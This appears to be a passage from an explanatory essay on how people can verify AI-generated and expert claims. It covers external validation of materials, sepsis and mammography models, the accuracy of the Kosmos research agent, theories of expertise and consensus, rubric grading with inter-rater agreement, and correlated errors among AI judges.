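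In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida tested database predictions with a stricter definition of success. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They tried to make 34 compounds by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Three clearly succeeded. A fourth formed a new ordered structure, but not the predicted one. Ten formed disordered versions of the prediction, and most of the rest separated into several substances or formed something the team could not identify.

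Even this team, which was watching for the problem, chose three compounds that were already known, and found the earlier reports only in a later, more thorough search. The Materials Project had labelled one of the compounds "theoretical", although it was in the standard database of measured crystals. An X-ray pattern cannot confirm that a compound is new, because that depends on whether anyone has reported it before.

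The results also suggest that some of the failures could be avoided with little effort by using a separate model that estimates from a compound's formula how likely its atoms are to be disordered. All six targets that formed the predicted structure, including those already known, had estimates of 20% or less, while nine of the ten disordered targets had estimates above 50%. However, several compounds with an estimate of 1% did not form.

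### Patients at other hospitals

In medicine, a developer usually has results from some hospitals, and a doctor wants to know whether they hold at another. Epic, which sells medical records software, offered hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 at separating patients with sepsis from the others, on a scale where chance scores 0.5. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*).

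Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert level the researchers studied, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, while raising alerts for 6,971 stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics, the patients for whom an alert is most useful. Sepsis has no single decisive test, so researchers have to choose a definition, and that choice may explain some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected the model to perform much better.

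The more recent MASAI trial tested Transpara, ScreenPoint Medical's AI system for reading mammograms. Researchers led from Lund University ran the trial at four screening sites in Sweden and published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. They then followed the women for two years to see which of them developed cancer between screenings. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the AI group did no worse. Screening also caught a larger share of the cancers in the AI group, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no increase in false alarms.

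This is much better evidence than a comparison with radiologists' opinions, because the cancers that appeared later did not depend on what anyone had thought of the images. It was also slow to collect. The first women joined in 2021, so the software was about five years old by the time the results came out.

### Findings from AI research agents

Some AI systems now carry out whole studies. Edison Scientific's Kosmos takes a dataset and a research question and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then produces reports in which every statement cites code or a publication. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. Without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, the scientists had to reproduce each result with their own analysis or find their own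 support for it in the literature.

The paper gives the total and the percentages, and only one set of whole numbers fits them:

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Statement about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos did worst on interpretations, which are usually what a reader wants from a study. Only 19 interpretations were checked, so the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developer's team also chose the three reports, which it described as representative. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to claim too much and to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. A typical report contains three or four findings with about 25 claims each. At the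 average error rate, about 15 to 20 of the report's claims would be wrong, and nothing in the report marks which ones.

The paper presents seven discoveries. Three reproduce results other researchers had already reached, and four are new. The team checked them by repeating the analysis or by looking for the same pattern in other existing data, but describes no completed laboratory experiment designed to test any of them. One finding is that a protein called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. Kosmos's statistical analysis and a separate human analysis of the same data each picked out 32 proteins, 31 of which were the same. Kosmos also suggested that a genetic variant affects SOD2 by disrupting a particular binding site, but current databases predict no such site there. Laboratory tests of the SOD2 findings were still under way when the paper appeared.

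Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), two researchers unconnected with Edison, tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology in *When AI Does Science*. They checked whether randomly chosen genes would have done as well as the genes Kosmos chose. The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that guards against cancer. This claim failed because the data covered only four cell lines and 76% of random gene sets showed a relationship at least as strong. A 12-gene test for predicting whether prostate cancer would return gave a mixed result. It ranked patients better than most random sets of 12 genes did, but many random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients just as widely.

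Of the two genes named in the third hypothesis, CDO1 stood out. Its activity before radiation predicted part of the response in 16 breast cancer cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes predicted it as well as CDO1 did. Nusrat and Nusrat call this finding well supported, which seems generous because Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the same dataset they used to test it. If a dataset covers 20,000 genes, 0.39% is 78 genes, and a system that looks for strong relationships will naturally return one of those. The test shows that the relationship exists in these 16 cell lines, but somebody would have to measure cells outside the dataset to find out whether it holds in others.

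Outside checks like this are still rare. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds that independent checking for hidden flaws at an earlier stage, when an agent designs the study, "remains close to absent". For example, an agent may compare groups that differ in a way unrelated to the hypothesis. Rerunning the agent's code would not reveal this flaw, because the code can correctly carry out a flawed comparison.

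### Choosing what to test

The large materials databases each list about 100,000 compounds that calculations predict to be stable. The A-Lab, working around the clock, attempted 57 targets in 17 days. At that rate, one such laboratory would need about 82 years to attempt every compound in a single database, and the databases keep growing. Biology experiments are often slower, and the MASAI trial needed two years of follow-up for each woman. Somebody therefore has to decide which claims to test.

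The choice strongly affects how good the predictions look. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe two other teams that listed predicted compounds and tried to make them. One team kept to a single family of well-understood compounds, and 15 of its 16 attempts gave the predicted structure. The other looked for sulfides and selenides in combinations of elements with no known compounds, and all 15 of its attempts failed. Someone who knew only the first team's results would be far too confident in predictions like the second team's.

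Experts often choose to test the claims they already find plausible. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses, such as which existing drugs might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), expert scientists guided that work and decided which proposals to try first on cancer cells in the laboratory. This is a sensible way to find a drug, but a success reflects the experts' judgement as well as the system's, and is little evidence about the proposals they passed over. Kosmos also relies on specialists, who need a lot of time to pick out its valuable findings.

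A random sample of a system's claims would give a less biased estimate of their accuracy, but testing that sample would take weeks of furnace time on compounds chemists expect to fail.

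## Which experts count as the relevant ones

Materials scientists could settle much of the argument about the A-Lab by looking at the X-ray patterns. Most other people could not judge the chemistry and had to decide which of two qualified teams to believe, one reporting 41 new compounds and the other none.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman finds this too pessimistic, because a novice who cannot follow either expert's reasons may still have evidence that one of them has better reasons than the other. He lists five sources of such evidence:

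- the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to assess them, including degrees and other credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records.

### Goldman's five sources and AI systems

Novices usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion. But they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as modest evidence of greater expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them too. A chatbot can answer almost any objection within seconds, and will often argue the opposite view just as fluently if the user asks. Its ready replies are therefore very weak evidence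 of expertise, although a person who could reply to everything would probably have studied the subject for years. A patient who tests a chatbot's diagnosis by arguing with it is relying on the kind of evidence that AI has weakened most.

Credentials have also lost some of their value. A medical degree shows that established doctors judged its holder competent. AI systems can pass many of the same written exams, but these cover only a small part of what a doctor needs to know. Examiners can assume that a candidate who has spent years on hospital wards has picked up much of the rest, but they have no grounds to assume this of an AI system. DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that Goldman's definition of an expert fits people but not language models, though language models can count as credible experts in limited circumstances.

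Agreement from other experts still helps verify a claim if they have examined it themselves, but not if they are only repeating a leader's opinion.

Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than people because they work without social or economic pressure. But their developers face such pressure and choose how to train them. A user can easily find out who built a chatbot, but can seldom tell whether the developer's interests affected a particular answer.

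Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about which experts to trust. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who watches someone get many such predictions right can conclude that the person knows something, without learning any astronomy. The same goes for an AI system that forecasts tomorrow's rain, which cannot fake this kind of success by writing fluently.

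But many claims never become this easy to check. If a chatbot advises against an operation and the patient follows the advice, nobody will see what the operation would have done. For such claims, outsiders need experts to judge the system's record, so they again have to decide which experts to rely on.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

The kind of expertise a checker has also matters. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes two kinds. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as running its experiments. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. An *American Scientist* review of their later book on the subject gives Collins himself as the model case of interactional expertise. He studied physicists who search for gravitational waves until he could pass for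 an expert in conversation, although he could not perform their experiments or work through the mathematics.

Some checks need contributory experts. Only someone who knew how to fit a crystal structure to an X-ray pattern could see that the A-Lab's products were disordered, for example. Other checks need someone who can talk to several kinds of specialist, such as a hospital manager who hears from statisticians, nurses and doctors before deciding whether to buy a sepsis alarm.

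Conversation used to be a fair test of interactional expertise, because people mostly learned to talk like specialists by spending time with them. Language models learn from what specialists have written and can talk like specialists in almost any field. A layperson may therefore mistake a system's command of a field's language for the ability to do the field's work.

Collins and Evans also count some people without formal qualifications as experts. One of their cases is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, who knew things about their animals and land that government scientists overlooked when dealing with fallout from Chernobyl. They call such people experience-based experts and reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. They stress that these experts form small specialist groups and are not spread throughout the population, so a debate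 can include the farmers without being opened to everyone. By the same reasoning, kjfriedo, who located copies of Urquhart's books and read the cipher from scans, was a relevant checker with or without a history degree.

### Claims that span two fields

Expertise in one field can mislead people about another. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and found it did not work as he said. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses Pauling as an example of a trespasser, someone competent in one field who judges questions in another where they lack the evidence or the skills to interpret it.

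Ballantyne is more concerned with a less obvious kind of trespassing, which happens when a question needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. He calls such questions hybridized. Specialists from each field can easily overstep their competence because the question belongs partly to their field.

AI systems produce many claims that draw on more than one field. Suppose a system analyses tree rings and medieval tax records and concludes that drought, not plague, emptied a group of villages in the 1350s. A specialist in tree rings can check when the droughts occurred, but she may not know that a household could vanish from the tax records because it had become too poor to pay or the collector had died. A historian can judge what the records mean but may not know whether the tree-ring series is long enough to date a drought to within five years. Each could honestly approve their own half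 of the argument, and the conclusion could still be wrong.

Ballantyne discusses three defences a trespasser might offer:

- The other field has nothing relevant to contribute. This is sometimes true, as with astrology, but it takes considerable effort for an outsider to establish.
- The trespasser's own evidence settles the question. If it did, it would be hard to explain why specialists in the other field are still arguing.
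- The trespasser's skills carry over to the other field.

Ballantyne expects the third to be among the most common. There is evidence that skills can carry over. In a 1941 experiment, boys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some had first learned how water bends light, and when the experimenters changed the depth, these boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit the target again. But the new task depended on the same physical principle as the old one. Ballantyne concludes from later research that people often fail to transfer skills between fields, and that many who fail believe they have succeeded. Even when the skills transfer, the trespasser lacks the other field's evidence.

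A system's success in mathematics is weak evidence that it reads tax records well. Similarly, an engineer who knows how the system was trained has no special ability to vouch for its claims about the fourteenth century.

Ballantyne sees two good options for most trespassers. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when he studied the neuroscience of free will, or they can stick to narrower questions. He also allows conditional answers. The tree-ring specialist could say that if the tax records show people leaving in 1353, then a drought came at the right time to explain it. The historian could then check the tax records. Somebody still has to make sure that both mean the same villages and years, and someone with interactional expertise in both fields would be well suited to do that.

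### What makes a community's criticism useful

Once the right fields are involved, their members still have to be able to correct one another. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that data count as evidence for a hypothesis only in the light of background assumptions, and that people often fail to notice their own. Others who do not share the assumptions are more likely to see them. She therefore treats objectivity as something that communities achieve through criticism. Thompson, in *The Deep Sociality of Science*, summarises the four norms that Longino thinks a community has to meet:

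1. There are established venues for criticism.
2. Critics appeal to shared, public standards.
3. The community responds to criticism, a norm often called uptake.
4. Intellectual authority is shared equally among qualified practitioners, so that nobody's assumptions are protected by power or dismissed for lack of it. Longino later called this tempered equality.

The A-Lab dispute meets these norms fairly well. A chemist at another university could start the challenge on social media, both teams judged structures by how well they fit the X-ray patterns, and the Berkeley team issued a correction. The critics also exposed the background assumption that a product would have the ordered structure listed in the database.

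Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, objects that Longino's norms rest on a form of political liberalism, although she defends them mainly as a way to gain knowledge. Any rule about who may speak with authority excludes some people, and not all of them are irrational or acting in bad faith. Sample's examples include people who wanted to treat COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine and resented medical institutions' preference for randomised trials over anecdotes. He wants philosophers who propose such rules to defend the social order that comes with them.

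The objection is not a reason to believe the anecdotes. Large trials found that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients hospitalized with COVID-19, and their results did not depend on anyone's politics. The objection is stronger where no trial can decide the matter. The fourth norm also gives authority only to "qualified" practitioners but does not specify who they are. In the drought example, the norms would govern how historians and climate scientists argue with each other, but not whether an archaeologist should join them.

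### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Outsiders seldom follow these arguments in detail. They are more likely to hear that experts agree, but experts can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. In 1956, leading geneticists drafted a report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the effects of atomic radiation, and in it they hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would claim the subject unless geneticists presented a united front, and that the public could not cope with uncertainty.

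Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), uses this case to show that people can deliberately reach a consensus that does not result from knowledge. A consensus may also be true by luck, or false because the available evidence or a shared bias misled everyone. From the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, but bacteria caused most of them. Several separate factors supported the mistake: a prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, the stomach seemed too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies were selling patented antacids that patients had to keep taking.

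Miller argues that agreement probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Three conditions help to rule out the alternatives:

- **Social calibration.** The people who agree use the same standards of evidence, formal methods and basic picture of the subject, so they are not merely agreeing on a vague phrase.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Different kinds of evidence all seem to point the same way, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against the conclusion.
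- **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, interests and outlook.

Suppose cardiologists agree that a chatbot gives safe advice about irregular heartbeats. The first condition requires them to share a definition of "safe". One cardiologist might mean that the chatbot never misses an emergency, and another that it does no worse than a telephone helpline. The second requires reviews of its answers, tests with simulated patients and follow-up of real patients to give similar results. The third requires agreement from rural doctors as well as specialists in large hospitals, and from people with no financial tie to the product.

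Miller defends the third condition with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Studies of several kinds support it, but tobacco companies funded all of them. This makes their apparent agreement much less convincing, even if nobody can find a flaw in any one study. However, his conditions are matters of degree, and they set no threshold for when a consensus is good enough. Diversity also seems much less important when a program can check the claim. If several separately written kernels accept a formal proof, the social background of the people who ran them hardly affects how strong that evidence is.

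*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* also discusses the problem that somebody has to choose which expert consensus to use to guide AI systems. A list of lasting scientific facts, such as that the Sun is a star, is fairly safe but leaves out most of what people argue about. Experts are most likely to reach permanent agreement on the easiest questions. When an AI system produces a surprising claim, there is often no consensus to compare it with.

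### When expert judgement is the standard

Experts were wrong about ulcers, and treating patients with antibiotics could expose the error. But no measurement can show how strongly a chatbot should urge a frightened user with a mild symptom to see a doctor, or how much blame a fair account of the Second World War should give to the Treaty of Versailles. Testers can check parts of these answers, such as the date of the treaty or the usual course of a disease. For the rest, they ask experts to judge the answer and treat that judgement as the standard.

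They usually do this with graders and a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer should contain or avoid:

1. Experts agree on the rubric and try it on sample answers.
2. Two or more graders apply it to the same answers without seeing each other's marks.
3. The testers calculate how often the graders agree, allowing for agreement by chance.
4. The testers settle the disagreements by discussion, by a vote or by asking a more senior expert.
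5. If there are too many answers for people to mark, the testers build an automated judge and compare its marks with those of the experts.

Suppose two doctors each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They agree on 80, and each accepts 70.

| | Doctor B accepts | Doctor B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A accepts | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Doctor A rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
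| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Agreement of 80% sounds high, but some of it would occur even if the doctors marked at random. Two people who each accepted 70% of answers at random would both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and so would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

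The doctors thus achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. People often call such a value "moderate", but that label is only a convention. With 100 answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.71.

A kappa of 0.52 is good evidence that the doctors are responding to something in the answers. It may be enough for comparing two chatbots' average marks over many answers, as long as the doctors are not biased towards either chatbot. But it does not justify relying on one doctor's verdict about one answer, since Doctor B accepts ten of the 30 answers that Doctor A rejects.

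Kappa also does not show whether the doctors are right. If every answer is either acceptable or unacceptable, one doctor is wrong in each of the 20 disagreements, so their average accuracy cannot be above 90%. It could be far lower, because they could both be wrong about many of the 80 answers they agree on. For example, two doctors who trained before 1980 might have agreed perfectly about the cause of ulcers and both been wrong.

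Kappa also depends on how common bad answers are. If each doctor had accepted 90 answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 82% and kappa about −0.11. They would have both accepted the same 80 answers and not agreed on a single rejection. This matters for medical advice, where the dangerous answers that graders most need to recognise may be rare. A report of 80% agreement could describe either pair of doctors, so testers should publish the full table.

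### HealthBench

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, is a well-known example of grading with rubrics. It contains 5,000 conversations about health between an AI system and a patient or health worker. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote rubrics containing 48,562 different criteria in total. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A system's score for an answer is its total points divided by the most it could have earned.

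A rubric for answers about an irregular heartbeat might give 10 points for telling the user to get urgent help if they faint and 5 for asking how long the problem has lasted, and deduct 8 for presenting a diagnosis as certain. An answer that gave the warning and presented a diagnosis as certain, but didn't ask how long the problem had lasted, would get 2 points out of 15, or 13%. The score depends heavily on the weights, and no experiment shows that the warning should count exactly twice as much as the question.

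OpenAI's GPT-4.1, rather than a physician, decided whether each answer met each criterion. OpenAI compared its decisions with physicians' decisions on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. The conversations fall into seven themes, such as emergencies and dealing with uncertainty. In five of them, GPT-4.1's decisions matched the physicians' decisions better than the average physician's did.

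This is reasonable evidence that the model can apply those 34 criteria about as consistently as a physician. It is weaker evidence about the thousands of criteria written for individual conversations, and matching the average physician is a modest achievement where physicians often disagree. OpenAI also built the test, recruited the physicians and supplied the automated grader, and it uses the results to compare its own models with competitors' models.

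### An automated judge trained on expert opinion

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for judging AI systems' answers about the news. Most of the team work at Forum AI, which builds such evaluations. They interviewed senior experts about real AI answers, asking what the experts noticed and what would have changed their minds, and used the interviews to write editorial standards. A largely separate group of experts then marked answers by those standards, and the team adjusted an automated judge to match these experts' marks as closely as possible.

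They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works with more than two graders and more than two categories. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the two doctors above, this gives 1 − 0.20 / 0.42, again about 0.52. On answers held back for testing, two experts reached an alpha of 0.72 for political neutrality, so they disagreed about 28% as often as chance would predict. They reached 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of the quality of the sources cited.

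The automated judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' agreed marks for neutrality. An F1 score is 1 when the judge flags exactly the answers the experts flagged, and falls when it flags others or misses some. Judges adjusted this way also did much better on source quality than leading AI models without the adjustment. Some advantage is expected, because the team built its judge to reproduce this kind of mark.

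It is harder to say whether the experts' marks should be the standard. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that expert intuition is reliable when a subject has regular patterns and experts get enough feedback to learn them. A doctor who sends a patient home may find out the next day that this was a mistake. An editor who calls an article neutral gets complaints, but no later event shows who was right. By these conditions, the case for deferring to experts is weaker for neutrality than for many medical decisions.

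The team recognises that experts sometimes disagree reasonably and deeply. In those cases it asks a larger group and, if that group cannot agree either, takes a majority vote. This gives the automated judge a single answer to train on but hides the disagreement. If historians split six to five over whether an account of a war is fair, the judge is trained on the same label as if they had all agreed. Reporting the split would be more informative for such questions.

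### Who is missing from the panel

When experts' judgement is the standard, choosing the experts partly decides what counts as a good answer. HealthBench used physicians from many countries, but not panels of nurses, pharmacists or patients. A physician might reward a complete list of possible causes, while a nurse on a telephone helpline might know that callers stop listening after the second one. Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed senior experts, including former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and executives of large financial institutions. The team deliberately included a range of professional and intellectual views, but people who reach such posts may still share assumptions that a junior doctor or a bank's customers would question.

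Miller gives examples of what a narrow community can miss. In the 1920s, the US government gave new immigrants intelligence tests that assumed knowledge of American culture, so many people who did badly may simply have been unfamiliar with it. The testers could have agreed perfectly about how to mark the answers and still missed this problem. A recent immigrant would have been more likely to see it, even without training in psychology.

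The usual objection to wider panels is that they can dilute competence. If three specialists are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 97% of the time. Adding two people who can only guess lowers this to about 92%. Collins and Evans have a similar concern. They accept that people without formal qualifications can be experts, but want a clear limit on who takes part in technical decisions.

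The calculation assumes that everyone votes on the same question, but a panel can instead ask each expert about the part they know, much as the historian and the tree-ring specialist can divide the question about the villages. It can ask a patient who has taken a drug for ten years how hard the side effects are to live with, and a pharmacologist what happens if the dose is halved. Someone still has to decide how to divide the question and whom to ask, as OpenAI did for HealthBench.

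## Why agreement among checkers can mislead

The usual case for trusting a panel of specialists over a single one assumes that they make mistakes independently. But specialists often learn from the same textbooks, and AI systems learn from much the same text, so they can share mistakes. An outsider cannot tell agreement on a shared mistake from agreement on the truth.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

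In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why a majority can be more reliable than its members. His jury theorem, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies to AI systems, says that the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. In its simplest form it assumes that:

- there are two possible verdicts, and one of them is right
- each voter is right more than half the time
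- the voters' mistakes are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong does not change the chance that another is.

Suppose five checkers are each right 80% of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

By Condorcet's jury theorem, if nine checkers judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time. The theorem works in reverse when checkers are usually wrong. If five independent checkers are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time. This can happen when a true claim contradicts what a field teaches, as the bacterial theory of ulcers once did.

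Now suppose that half the time the five checkers share one verdict, perhaps because they all consult the same handbook, and that the handbook is also right 80% of the time. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.80, or about 87%, of cases. Adding checkers would help little, because the figure can never rise above 90%.

Unanimous verdicts suffer most:

| Vote | Verdicts that are right, if the checkers are always independent | Verdicts that are right, if they share one verdict half the time |
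|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 4–1 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 3–2 | 80% | 80% |

In the last column, a 4–1 vote is better evidence than a 5–0 vote, because the dissent shows that at least one of the five wasn't using the handbook. Someone who saw only the votes would probably think the 5–0 vote was better evidence.

Kohli found a similar problem with real AI systems. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. Independent models with the same individual records would have been right about 94% of the time as a panel. The actual panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and on those they were wrong 9.1% of the time, when independence would have predicted about 0.02%. (Some of these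 "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence, since the standard is itself an opinion.)

### How many independent checkers a group is worth

Statisticians summarise shared mistakes with an effective number of checkers. To calculate it, record a 1 each time a checker is wrong about a claim and a 0 each time the checker is right. If each checker's record has variance *v*, and any two records have correlation *r*, then the average of *n* records has variance

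*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent records would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

A group of *n* checkers counts as *n* independent checkers if *r* is 0 and as only one if *r* is 1. Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10/7.12, or about 1.4, independent checkers. Adding more checkers moves this number toward 1/*r* but never past it, so even a thousand of them would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5.

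The effective number of checkers measures variance, not how often the majority is right. The five checkers with the handbook have an error correlation of 0.5, so they are worth about 1.7 independent checkers. Another five could also be right 80% of the time on average, but never err on two thirds of claims. On the remaining third, the hard claims, each would be wrong 60% of the time, independently of the others. Their error correlation would also be 0.5, so their effective number would be the same. But their majority would be right on only 32% of the hard claims, and so on 77% of all claims, compared with 87% for the first group. A single member of the second group, picked at random, would be right more often than its majority, on 80% of claims.

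In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI models to pick the better of two answers to a prompt. Three leading models were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges, yet their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed group of eleven stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, but its majority was right slightly less often, at 91.5%.

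The effective number is more useful for deciding how confident to be in an average. Suppose ten AI judges compare two chatbots on 100 questions. A tester who treats the 1,000 votes as separate evidence will overestimate how certain the result is. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 questions from one part of their data. The difference was significant in 79% of the samples when they treated every vote as separate evidence, but in 52% when they counted each question once.

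### Experts who would have agreed anyway

Goldman argued that an extra expert who would agree with the others whether or not they were right adds nothing to a novice's evidence. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Her endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. A novice who began with even odds should then be 80% confident. A second expert with the same record and independent mistakes multiplies the odds by four again, which raises the novice's confidence to 94%.

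But if the second person endorses whatever the first one does, the second endorsement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. It multiplies the odds by one and leaves the novice at 80%. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe everything he says, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word, however many of them there are.

Two philosophers have replied that a second opinion can keep some of its value even when it depends on the first. David Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, points out that a follower may be good at choosing whom to follow. If she had good reasons for picking this guru over a dozen others, her choice is evidence about the guru. Jennifer Lackey (2013), in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence*, argues that people who rely on a source often monitor its reliability and would stop believing it if something seemed wrong. Suppose a follower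 rejects a quarter of the false claims that the first expert endorses, and none of the true ones. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1/0.75, or 1.33, and raises the novice's confidence from 80% to 84%.

Both replies are convincing, but neither refutes Goldman's narrower point. Lackey's follower would not agree whatever the source said, so Goldman's argument does not apply to her. Coady's follower might, but her agreement is evidence about the source, which adds little for someone who already knows the source's record. That evidence also counts only once. If a hospital tests six chatbots and adopts one, the choice is evidence that this chatbot is good. If the hospital then passes on the chatbot's next thousand diagnoses unread, its endorsement gives patients no further reason to believe any of them. A patient could learn more by asking how often the hospital's doctors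 have overruled the chatbot.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

AI systems from different developers can make the same errors even when they don't share answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. One of its datasets contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

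Copies of one model make more similar errors than different models do. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on questions about popular misconceptions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. In a simulated betting market, 40 copies of one model were collectively right 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

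These models are old by late-2026 standards, but researchers have also tested newer ones. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three developers. *FinGREAT* (2026) compares Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on classifying passages from financial documents. The two models were equally accurate. Of 483 passages, 43 were misclassified by at least one of them and 27 by both, so each made 35 errors. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared two or three. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models in the test, so most of the 27 were classified correctly by at least one other model.

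| Source | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Copies of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B or GLM-4 9B | 0.68 | 1.4 out of 10 |
| Begin and colleagues | Different models from the same four | 0.40 | 2.2 out of 10 |
| Kohli | Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.39 | 2.2 out of 9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 out of 3 |
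| *FinGREAT* | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | About 0.75, calculated from the shared errors | 1.1 out of 2 |

The table shows that correlation among models has persisted as they have improved, but not whether it is rising, because the tasks differ. Using many more models does not solve the problem either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) finds that 32 models were worth only about two independent votes on language tasks like Kohli's.

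Polling several models can be less accurate than using one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a user would not have known which model to believe. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

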